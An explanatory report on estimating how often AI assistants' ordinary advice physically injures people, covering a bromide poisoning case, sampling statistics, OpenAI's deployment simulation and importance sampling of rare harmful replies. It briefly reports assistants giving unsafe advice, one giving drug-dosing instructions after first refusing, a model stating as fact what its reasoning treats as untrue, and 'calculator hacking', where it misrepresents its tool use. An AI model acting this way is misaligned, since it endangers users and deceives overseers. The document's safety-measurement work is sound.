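# Measuring physical injuries from ordinary AI assistant advice

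## What counts as an injury from advice, and how much advice is given

AI assistants are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. People ask them how to bring down a fever, wire a socket, preserve food or climb a mountain, and some of the answers would hurt anyone who followed them. It is hard to find out how often people are injured this way, and how badly. Medicines must be monitored after approval, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) point out in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* that health advice from language models (the systems behind the assistants) has nothing comparable. An estimate has to combine records of conversations, expert judgement of the answers, studies of what people do next, and hospital data.

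### The bromide case

A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric or medical history, and at first he reported taking no medicines or supplements. A blood test put his chloride at 126 mmol/L, against a normal range of 98 to 108. The reading was falsely high because the usual laboratory method counts high levels of bromide as chloride. Within a day of admission he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the doctors put him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. His bromide level was 1,700 mg/L, against a reference range with an upper limit of 7.3.

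The diagnosis was bromism, a type of poisoning that doctors knew well a century ago, when many over-the-counter remedies contained bromide salts. As he recovered, the man said he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) but could find advice only on cutting down the sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment with cutting out the chloride. He consulted ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, and for three months he replaced his salt with sodium bromide bought online. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still stable without medication two weeks after discharge.

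His doctors published the case as *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They could establish the poison, its level in his blood and the illness it caused. But they never had the chat log, and they inferred only from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. By their account, he had read that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

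That rerun is weak evidence of what the man saw because, as the doctors say, replies vary with the wording and the earlier conversation. A news article, *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*, describes a ChatGPT reply that offered bromide only as a substitute in cleaning or disinfecting. So the man may have read a recommendation to eat bromide, a bare list of chemical substitutes, or a correct answer about cleaning that he misapplied. When Live Science asked for comment for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, OpenAI pointed to its terms, which say its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Those terms may determine who is responsible, but they don't change how many people follow the advice.

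### From question to injury

For advice to cause an injury, someone has to ask a question, the answer has to be unsafe, the person has to act on it, an injury has to follow, and that injury must be one that would not have happened otherwise. The same chain would run through a hiker whom rescuers had to fetch or a forager who ate the wrong mushroom. Written as a product, it is:

*injuries caused = questions asked × chance the answer is unsafe × chance the person acts on it × chance an injury follows × chance it would not have happened otherwise*

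Each chance is calculated as if everything before it in the line has happened, and uncertainty about any one of them makes the result uncertain too. In the bromide case, there is good evidence for the action and the injury, but it is not known what the answer said or whether the man would have taken bromide without it.

An *unsafe answer* is one that could physically injure someone who acted on it, through what it says or what it leaves out. It is unsafe even if nobody follows it. The injured person may also be someone who never used the assistant. In one conversation that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, for example, the assistant advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an exposed infant.

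An answer makes an *error of commission* when it recommends something harmful, and an *error of omission* when it leaves out a warning or an action whose absence could cause harm. If ChatGPT told the man to season his food with bromide, it made an error of commission. The reply his doctors got, which included bromide with no health warning, is closer to an error of omission. Omissions are harder to count because a grader (the person or AI model labelling answers as safe or unsafe) must first decide what a good answer would have contained.

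That decision depends on who is asking. Fasting carries little risk for a healthy adult but much more for someone with an ulcer. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had an AI model score conversations twice, first on their own and then with what the same user had revealed in earlier chats. About a quarter of the conversations that looked acceptable on their own were rated high-risk the second time. Anyone reporting a count of unsafe answers therefore has to state whether they mean unsafe for an average reader or for the actual one.

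*Severity* is how bad the injury would be, on a stated scale from none to death. The estimate should treat it separately, because a thousand upset stomachs and one death are different results even if a formula weights them equally. The simplest way is to calculate the product for each level of the scale.

The last factor in the product depends on the *baseline*, meaning the advice, if any, that the person would have had without the assistant. The man's doctors thought it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have mentioned sodium bromide to a patient looking for a salt substitute. They are probably right, but he was reading on his own, not choosing between ChatGPT and an expert. Many others are in a similar position. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations among American users take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m.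 to 5 p.m. At eleven at night, the realistic alternative may be a search engine, a relative or waiting until morning.

*Excess injuries* are the injuries that occur with the assistant minus those that would occur under the baseline. The figure can be negative, because advice also prevents injuries, and the product above counts only the ones it causes. OpenAI describes a woman in San Francisco whose mother, in Indonesia, had suddenly lost vision, which the family blamed on fatigue. ChatGPT's reply raised the possibility of a hypertensive crisis and a stroke. The mother went into hospital and has since recovered 95% of the vision in the affected eye. OpenAI chose this story to promote its product, so it doesn't show how often such cases happen, but the total still has to subtract them.

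### What to divide by

*Prevalence* is the share of answers that are unsafe in a stated set of conversations. The set and the unit matter as much as the share. In an invented example, an assistant gives a million answers about household wiring, 20,000 people go on to do the job, and ten of them get a shock that needs treatment. That is ten injuries per million answers, or one per 2,000 jobs. If the assistant starts telling people to hire an electrician, and half of the 20,000 decide not to do the job themselves, the rate per answer halves but the rate per job stays the same, because the instructions are no better for those who carry on.

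The share of users who receive risky advice can be much higher than the share of conversations that contain it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found 15,555 health conversations in them. Google's Gemini model scored the replies from 1 (most dangerous) to 7, and the researchers called a conversation high-risk if its worst reply scored 3 or lower. Depending on the country, 21% to 26% of conversations were high-risk, but 52% to 62% of users had at least one. The rate per answer is probably lower than either, since one bad reply is enough to make a long conversation count as high-risk.

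Those conversations came from 754 people, an average of about 21 each. If everyone had held exactly 21, and each conversation had independently had a one-in-five chance of being high-risk, 99% of people would have had at least one high-risk conversation. The actual share is far smaller. Some people ask much more than others, and risky questions cluster in certain users, so multiplying the rate per conversation doesn't give the rate per person. The risk scores are also estimates from an AI model, and the study observed no injuries.

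*Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. This figure comes from users' real conversations with the deployed assistant, which makes it more telling than a laboratory test. But OpenAI gives no starting rate, so we can't tell how many responses still have problems. If the starting rate was one in a hundred, 2,900 responses in a million still have a problem; if it was one in a million, only 0.29 in a million do. The measure may also count factual problems that aren't dangerous, and it can miss dangerous omissions in responses with no factual errors.

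### Where the boundary runs

An injury counts here if it is physical and accidental and the person asking meant no harm. Self-harm and deliberate misuse, such as asking how to poison someone, don't count, for practical as well as moral reasons. When the person's aim is harmless, the dangerous answer is the wrong or incomplete one, but a grader would have to reverse that standard for a would-be poisoner, who could use an accurate answer to hurt someone. Chat logs often don't show the person's aim, since someone with either aim could ask "what can replace chloride?"

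Advice on recreational drugs is excluded too, though the case for excluding it is weaker. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1370* (2026) records the death of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old Californian, from an overdose. Nelson's mother said that his ChatGPT logs showed about 18 months of questions about drugs and doses, and alleged that the assistant sometimes gave detailed instructions after first refusing. A toxicology report found alcohol, Xanax and the plant drug kratom. Nothing in that account suggests that Nelson wanted to be hurt, and a question about how many grams to take looks much like a question about a painkiller. But he was seeking a high from substances known to be dangerous, and many would say the assistant should have refused to answer. Including such cases would also be defensible, and would raise the count of deaths.

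Psychiatric harm poses a different problem. In the bromide case, the man's most alarming symptoms were paranoia and hallucinations, which count as a physical injury because a chemical he swallowed produced them. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a case of new-onset psychosis in a chatbot user, which is excluded because the suspected cause is the conversation itself. Published figures seldom make this distinction. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's totals include conversations about emotional wellbeing, which made up 17% of health conversations in Brazil and 2% in Nigeria and were high-risk more often than general health questions. Their one-in-five figure is therefore not a rate for physical danger alone.

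### How much advice people ask for

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time of OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, its summary of a large usage study from September 2025. CTV News reported 900 million in late February 2026 and a billion active users by the end of July. Weekly users reached 1.2 billion on September 29, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports that, according to OpenAI, multiple accounts, devices and cookies can cause the same person to be counted more than once, which would make an injury rate per user too low.

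OpenAI reported in January 2026 that health made up more than 5% of all messages, and that one in four weekly users and over 40 million people a day asked about it. By June it counted more than 230 million people a week with questions about health and wellness. The share was similar in the donated histories from the four countries, which OpenAI had no part in selecting, where 7.7% of conversations were about health. Much of this carries little danger, such as the 1.6 to 1.9 million messages Americans send each week about health insurance. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a study of over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot in which roughly one in five concerned the person's own symptoms or conditions.

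The amount of practical advice given outside health is harder to estimate. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to sort a sample of messages by topic, and 28.3% were classed as "Practical Guidance". Tutoring accounts for 10.2 points of that, which leaves 18.1% for how-to advice, creative ideas, and health, fitness and beauty together. Cooking and recipes fall under "Seeking Information", which made up 21.3% of messages and consists mostly of looking up facts. How-to advice covers far more than risky tasks such as using ladders or wiring, so these figures are upper limits on the share of risky questions. Practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading uses in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

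Total volume in the 2025 study was over 2.5 billion messages a day, the figure in the title of UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Five per cent of that is 125 million health messages a day, or 875 million a week. OpenAI, however, refers to "billions" of health messages a week, which means at least two billion, and does not explain the difference. Traffic may have grown, the true share may be well above 5%, or the company may also count the assistant's replies. The table is based on one answer per message and an assumed rate of one unsafe answer per million.

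| Volume | Answers a week | Unsafe answers a week |
|---|---|---|
| All ChatGPT messages, 2025 | 17.5 billion | 17,500 |
| Health messages, at 5% of that total | 875 million | 875 |
| Health messages, at the lowest reading of "billions" | 2 billion | 2,000 |

If 99.9999% of an assistant's health answers are safe and 2,000 a week are not, it gives about 104,000 unsafe answers a year. Among 230 million people, that is one unsafe answer for every 115,000 users each week. If the same people came back every week, about one in 2,200 would get an unsafe answer over a year.

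Most of these unsafe answers will injure nobody. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one person in ten acts on such an answer, that one in ten of those is injured, and that half of the injuries would not have happened without the advice. The 2,000 unsafe answers then cause ten injuries a week, or about 520 a year. If both one-in-ten rates were one in a hundred instead, which the usage figures don't rule out, the total would be about five a year.

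## Choosing which conversations to examine

The rate of one unsafe answer per million is an assumption. Measuring the actual rate requires grading answers from *production traffic*, the conversations users have with a deployed assistant. Graders can't read all 2 billion health answers a week, so the estimate depends on which ones they read.

The simplest method is a random sample in which every answer from a given period has the same chance of selection. The share of unsafe answers in the sample estimates the share among all answers from that period. Researchers don't have to guess which questions are dangerous, so an answer about salt substitutes is as likely to be selected as one about chainsaws. The drawback is that graders spend nearly all their time on essays, computer code and holiday plans.

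### The size of a simple sample

Suppose a share *p* of all answers is unsafe and graders read *n* answers chosen at random. They should find about *np* unsafe ones. The standard error of their estimate of *p*, roughly the typical gap between the estimate and the true value, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). When unsafe answers are rare, this is about 1/√(*np*) as a fraction of *p*. Relative precision therefore depends on how many unsafe answers the graders find, regardless of how many safe ones they read. For a standard error of 10% of *p*, they need about 100 unsafe answers, which means grading about 10 million answers if 1 in 100,000 is unsafe.

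If an expert spends five minutes on each answer, reviewing 10 million answers takes more than 830,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly 500 people. Checking whether a new version of the assistant has halved the rate takes a similar number of answers, about 4.7 million from each version, with the usual settings (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real change).

AI graders make it more practical to examine this many conversations. Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, uses a language model to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can label over a million items a day at about 5% of the cost of human review. At a million a day, 10 million answers would take ten days. However, a grader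 that wrongly flagged one safe answer in a thousand would produce about a hundred false cases for every real one.

Graders with a smaller sample may find no unsafe answers, but they can still calculate an upper bound on the true rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent answers are all safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the upper bound is approximately 3/*n*.

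This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for more than 30 cases in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They were writing for fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications can rule out only a complication rate above about 3%.

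| Prevalence | Answers to grade, all safe, for a 95% upper bound at this rate | Answers to grade for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million |

If a company graded 30,000 health answers and found every one safe, the true rate of unsafe answers could still be 1 in 10,000. At 2 billion health answers a week, that would be 200,000 unsafe ones. The most serious cases are rarer and therefore harder to measure. If 1 in 100,000 answers is unsafe and 1 in 100 of those could kill, measuring the rate of deadly answers to within 10% takes a billion graded answers.

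### Screening before grading

Graders can do better by sampling dangerous topics more heavily. In *stratified sampling*, they divide the traffic into groups (strata), such as medicines, electrical work and tutoring, sample each group at its own rate, and weight the results by each group's share of the traffic. They can sample questions about medicines at a hundred times the rate of questions about poetry, provided they then give each poetry answer a hundred times the weight.

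*Two-phase sampling* creates the groups with a cheap but fallible test. Epidemiologists have long used it for rare diseases, giving everyone a questionnaire and a few people a full diagnosis. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* describes the standard form, in which researchers use the small group that gets both tests to find how often the cheap one is wrong, then correct the overall figure. For an assistant, the cheap test could be a small AI model that reads each answer and flags it if it might be dangerous. Experts would then grade a known fraction of the flagged answers and a known fraction of the rest.

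In a hypothetical case, 1 in 10,000 answers is unsafe, and the screen flags 1% of the traffic, which contains 80% of the unsafe answers. The experts have time to review 10,000 answers, so they take half from the flagged traffic and half from the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, per million of traffic | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Unsafe answers among them | 80 | 20 |
| Answers graded | 5,000 | 5,000 |
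| Unsafe answers the experts expect to find | 40 | 0.1 |
| Number each graded answer stands for, per million | 2 | 198 |
| Standard error, per million | 13 | 63 |

The screen gives the experts 40 unsafe answers to study, whereas a simple random sample of 10,000 would contain about one. It improves their estimate of the prevalence much less, because of the 5,000 unflagged answers in the sample. Nine times in ten, none of those is unsafe, and the estimate is 80 per million when the true figure is 100. About one time in eleven, one of them is unsafe. That answer is weighted to represent 198 unsafe answers, which raises the estimate to about 278 per million. The estimate would be right on average over many repetitions, but the experts draw only one sample.

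The experts found no unsafe answers among the 5,000 unflagged ones they graded, but by the rule of three, the screen could still have missed up to about 590 per million. So even with 40 confirmed cases, they can't rule out a total of nearly 700 per million. The unflagged answers account for a fifth of the danger but about 96% of the variance (the square of the standard error). The experts' 10,000 gradings give about as precise an estimate as 24,000 would in a simple random sample.

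Part of the problem is the even split between flagged and unflagged answers. In theory, the best plan is to grade each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels, which is called Neyman allocation. Here that means grading about 1,700 flagged answers and 8,300 that the screen passed as harmless. The 10,000 gradings would then give the same precision as about 35,000 from a simple random sample, and a 10% standard error would take 285,000 gradings instead of a million.

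Improving the screen would be a more natural approach. If it caught 99% of unsafe answers and still flagged only 1% of the traffic, the same formula would give just 39,000 gradings. But that number is enough only if the 99% catch rate is already known. About half of the 39,000 would be unflagged answers, almost certainly all safe, and the rule of three would still allow about 150 missed cases per million, more than the whole true prevalence. Showing that the screen misses no more than one per million would require grading about 3 million unflagged answers and finding them all safe. A company whose experts grade only flagged answers avoids this extra grading, but it gets only a minimum for the prevalence, which it may mistake for an estimate.

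Shrout and colleagues worked out the best two-phase design for a fixed budget and found that, for a given disorder and a screen of given accuracy, the value of screening depends on its cost relative to diagnosis. In the example, the plan with 285,000 gradings needs about 48,000 flagged answers, which requires screening 4.8 million. If an expert grading costs $5 and a screening costs a tenth of a cent, the total is about $1.4 million, compared with $5 million for the simple sample. If a screening costs a dollar, the total is over $6 million and the simple sample is cheaper.

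*Two-Phase Sampling for Simultaneous Prevalence Estimation and Case Detection* (2004) makes the more general point that efficiency alone doesn't necessarily justify two phases, but a study that also needs cases for a second purpose may gain from them. A safety team is in much the same position, since it wants a rate and also 40 real examples whose severity it can judge and whose causes it can fix. The two aims require grading different answers, because the examples come from flagged answers and most of the uncertainty about the rate comes from unflagged ones.

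Pinterest's system replaces the two groups with a sliding scale. In simplified form, the chance of drawing an item is proportional to

*views × (risk score^γ + a small constant)*

and each violation found counts in inverse proportion to its chance of being drawn. The constant keeps even the most innocent-looking item in the running. The exponent γ sets how strongly the sample leans towards risky items, and at zero the score has no effect. With γ at 1, the share of violations in the sample rose between 6 and 11 times in the three policy areas that Dobi and colleagues describe. In their simulation, where 0.5% of items were violations, this narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. Raising γ to 2 brought a further 15% or so, and at 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1. The sample had leaned so far that an occasional violation with a low score carried an enormous weight, just as the unflagged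 answer did above.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), two researchers at Amazon, found similarly mixed results in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, which tested ways to monitor classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) with few labels. They combined strata with score-weighted draws inside each stratum. On a set of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 900 random ones. On breast cancer data, score-weighted draws alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores were misleading, and adding strata corrected this. They didn't use Neyman allocation because they considered it generally infeasible, as estimating how variable each group is would itself take many labels. The rarest errors in their data occurred at a rate of 0.44%, which is 440 times as common as 1 in 100,000.

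A screen for dangerous advice can also miss errors of omission. It can detect an alarming dose or an instruction to work on a live circuit because the words are there, but an answer about heating a tent that fails to mention carbon monoxide may contain nothing to detect. The answers the screen misses are therefore likely to differ in kind from those it catches, and experts who study only the flagged ones will get the wrong idea of what usually goes wrong.

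### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has sampled its own traffic at roughly the scale these calculations require, but to look for other faults. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called deployment simulation, which estimates how often a new model will misbehave before the model is released.

1. They draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
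2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. An AI grader with fixed instructions for each category labels the replies. The share it marks is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label real replies from the new model, and the team compares the two rates.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and the rest were split equally among three earlier models. The researchers forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They finalised the forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, and made those for the earlier models retrospectively.

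Most forecasts were close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. The table shows selected GPT-5.4 results from Williams and colleagues, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | none |
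| Disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2× |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4× |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
| "Calculator hacking" | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses the web browser as a calculator while appearing to run a search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay and the real product, such as tools that behaved differently. They calculate that with a perfect replay, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5×. This is reassuring for forecasting unsafe answers to plain questions, where tools matter less, but less so for answers that depend on a web search.

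Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor would have taken far less work than the simulation and been no less accurate on average. It would have been more accurate in 9 of the 20 categories. But the simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where behaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Those categories matter most because a company mostly wants to know whether a new model is more dangerous than the old one.

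The team left out users who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, Temporary Chats, OpenAI's own staff, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex, and anything sent to the models through other companies' apps. It also left out conversations with file attachments, for technical reasons, and considered only the "Thinking" models, which reason before they reply. Several of these exclusions are a problem for a study of injuries. Someone with an embarrassing symptom has good reason to choose a Temporary Chat. If photographs count as attachments, the sample also lacks conversations in which users send a picture of a rash, a fuse box or a mushroom, and identifying a mushroom from a photograph is among the most dangerous tasks an assistant can be given.

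An annual rate also needs a sample from the whole year. The GPT-5.4 conversations came from two weeks in March. In the earlier deployments, misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of that. Dangerous questions must vary at least as much, since people pick mushrooms in autumn and climb ladders to hang lights in December.

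OpenAI acknowledges that its simulation can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Simple random sampling has a similar limit. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, a sample of 200,000 contains about two unsafe answers, and at 1 in a million it usually contains none. Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions of the simulation could oversample risky conversations and correct for it afterwards. This is the stratified method, and it has the same problem with conversations that weren't flagged.

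### What outsiders can do

Only the company that runs an assistant has its production traffic. For everyone else, the closest substitute may be WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to two older ChatGPT models, and users agreed to have their chats released with identifying details removed. OpenAI's researchers tested WildChat as a substitute by replaying 100,000 of its conversations with newer models and comparing the results with the company's private figures.

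Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production traffic. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So an outsider with WildChat can roughly estimate a rate, but would often be wrong about whether a new model is an improvement.

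Some forecasts missed by much more than the average. In a companion analysis of five models, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that 95% of forecasts fell within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the true rate, or a factor of about 11. The worst forecasts were for six categories that they connect with agentic work, where the assistant carries out long tasks with tools. They describe the errors in these categories as about 37 times larger than elsewhere. That is hard to reconcile with the average of 3.6× they give for a group of eight categories that includes those six, so the size of the gap is doubtful. However, these forecasts were also significantly worse in a separate statistical test.

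Stating invented facts and presenting uncertain information as certain are two of the six, and of the six they most resemble bad advice about a medicine or a fuse box. An outsider estimating unsafe answers from WildChat should therefore expect to do worse than the 2.44× average.

The shortage of health conversations is partly due to the kind of conversations in the sample. About 67% have two user messages or fewer, and 3% contain only a greeting. People who know that their chats will be published may also keep their medical problems to themselves. If health nevertheless made up 5% of WildChat, as in the lowest estimate for ChatGPT, a sample of 100,000 conversations would contain 5,000 about health. Even if every answer in those 5,000 were safe, the upper bound on the share of health conversations with an unsafe answer would be 6 in 10,000. Using the full million conversations would lower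 it only to 6 in 100,000.

Outsiders can study unsafe advice more easily than deception. OpenAI's graders normally see the model's hidden reasoning, which helps show whether it meant to deceive, but outsiders don't have access to it. Advice injures people through what it says or leaves out, which anyone can read. The conversations are also public, so one research group can replay the same questions on several companies' assistants and another can check the grading.

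### A category that nobody counts

None of the 20 categories in the deployment simulation or the 19 in the WildChat analysis covers accidental injury from well-meant advice. The categories include self-harm, violent wrongdoing and extremism, and "violence" refers to graphic depictions. "Fabricated facts" applies only if the model's own reasoning shows that it knows the statement is untrue, so it would not cover an assistant that mistakenly tells a parent to give ten times the right dose.

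OpenAI's later system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, don't appear to fill the gap. The health chapter of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) consists of HealthBench, a set of test conversations about health, and mental health tests with simulated users. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026) add a second mental health benchmark. Their headings on health and hallucinations don't mention accidental injury, although a broader heading such as "Evaluations with Challenging Prompts" could cover it. The Astra card also includes a deployment simulation, but it simulates coding work by OpenAI's own staff, who are unlikely to ask Codex for medical advice.

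OpenAI describes deployment simulation as a general technique that could measure any property of a deployed model. Adding a category is not very difficult technically, since it takes little more than a definition, grading instructions and a check of the grader against experts. The company must already have something similar for medicine, because it tracks factual problems in real health responses. Wiring, ladders, home canning and mountain routes would need their own definitions.

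### Answers, conversations and users

The graders also have to decide whether to sample answers or conversations. If they sample single answers at random, as OpenAI in effect does, a conversation with forty answers is twenty times as likely to supply one as a conversation with two. If they sample conversations and grade one answer from each, both conversations have the same chance of being chosen, but the graders must weight each result by the number of answers in its conversation to get a rate per answer. Without that correction, their figure mostly reflects short conversations. Long ones may well be riskier, since they include people who are halfway through a job that has gone wrong.

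Once a grader has read a conversation, grading every answer in it takes little extra work, but those answers aren't independent. An assistant that misidentifies a mushroom in its first answer will probably explain how to cook it in the third. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of answers from each conversation and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten answers per conversation and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so 10,000 graded answers give about as much information as 3,600 independent ones. The rule of three also assumes independence, so if all 10,000 answers are safe, the upper bound on the rate of unsafe answers is closer to 3 in 3,600 than 3 in 10,000.

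Sampling users is the most demanding option, but it is the only one that directly gives the share of people who receive an unsafe answer. Dobi and colleagues, who call the equivalent figure for Pinterest "user reach", propose sampling users first and then items within each user, but leave the details to future work. Sampling users also lets graders see what a person revealed in earlier chats, which raised many of the risk ratings in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study. Researchers can match a conversation to a hospital record only if they know whose it was. Reading earlier chats and matching hospital records are both much more intrusive than reading an anonymous answer, and would need consent that many people won't give. Those who do consent may not be typical.

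OpenAI's simulation stops after one reply. In early experiments, the team continued the conversations for several turns and its forecasts did not meaningfully improve, but it tested this only on its own categories. Practical advice often takes several turns. For example, a parent asks how much paracetamol to give, the assistant asks what the child weighs, and it gives the dose in its next reply. A grader who sees only the question about weight will pass it as safe. In a repair job, each step may be harmless if the person has switched off the power, and the fault is that the assistant should have told them to do so six answers earlier.

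Replaying old conversations with a new model also distorts the results, because the users were responding to the old model. For example, if the old model asked for a child's weight before recommending a dose and the new one would not have, the replayed conversation still includes the user's answer. The new model then gives the right dose, and the grader can't tell that it would not have asked for the weight.

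## Estimating dangerous answers too rare to appear in a sample

Two parents who type the same question about a child's fever into the same assistant may get different answers. The model generates a reply one word or part of a word at a time, each selected partly at random, so an early choice can change the rest of the reply. Each question therefore has its own probability of an unsafe answer, or *per-question risk*. The prevalence of unsafe answers is the average of these risks, weighted by how often people ask each question.

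A prevalence of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every question carries a risk of 1 in 10,000. It could also mean that the assistant always answers one question in 10,000 unsafely and never errs on the others. Graders who read one answer to each of a random set of questions would get equally precise estimates in both cases. The difference lies in what they gain by asking again. If they read *k* answers to each of *m* questions, the variance of their estimate is

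*(variance of risk between questions) / m + (average of risk × (1 − risk)) / (m × k)*

Asking the same question repeatedly reduces only the second term. If every question carries the same risk, the first term is zero, and a hundred answers to one question are as informative as one answer to each of a hundred questions. The second term is zero if the assistant is always right or always wrong about a given question, in which case ninety-nine of the hundred answers to that question add no information.

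### Drawing from a worse version of the model

Repeating a harmful request reveals much that a single try misses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models, which anyone can download, on 313 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply.

| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
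|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may be due to errors by the grader, a small AI model. If it wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, 63% of requests would get at least one false flag in 10,000 tries. The low figure for Olmo suggests that false flags were rarer than that, at least on Olmo's replies.

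Nobody can ask every question 10,000 times, and at a risk of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 500 answers contains no unsafe one 95% of the time. *Importance sampling* gets round this by drawing answers from an altered version of the model that errs more often, then correcting for the alteration. An answer that the altered version gives a thousand times as often as the original counts for a thousandth:

*estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)*

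The sum runs over the *k* answers drawn. For each answer *x*, *p(x)* is the probability that the original model would give it, *q(x)* is the probability that the altered version would, and *h(x)* is 1 if the grader labels it unsafe and 0 if not. The fraction *p(x)/q(x)* is the likelihood ratio. Pinterest corrects its sample of items in much the same way.

Suppose an assistant, asked how much paracetamol to give a toddler, names ten times the right dose in 1 answer in 10,000, and an altered version does so in 1 in 5. Each overdose from the altered version has a likelihood ratio of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. Graders should find about 100 overdoses in 500 answers from the altered version. The likelihood ratios of 100 overdoses add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the true risk. The standard error is about 9% of that estimate. Reaching the same precision with the original assistant would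 take 1.25 million answers.

Real savings are much smaller, because dangerous answers come in many forms and the alteration doesn't make them all more common. Suppose overdoses account for half the risk, and the other half comes from answers that give the right dose but no limit on how often to repeat it. If the altered version omits the limit in only 1 answer in 10,000, each such answer has a ratio of 0.5. About 95% of samples of 500 will contain none of these answers, so their estimates will be half the true risk. Most of the other samples will contain one, which will make their estimates about ten times too high. Unflagged answers caused the same problem in two-phase sampling.

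Angell and colleagues limited this problem by searching a family of altered versions for the one likely to give the steadiest estimates. They compared its estimates with results from 10,000 ordinary replies per request. Importance sampling matched those results with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. But at that risk, 10,000 ordinary replies contain only about one harmful reply, so the comparison is a weak check on the smallest estimates. It also left out requests whose ordinary replies included nothing harmful.

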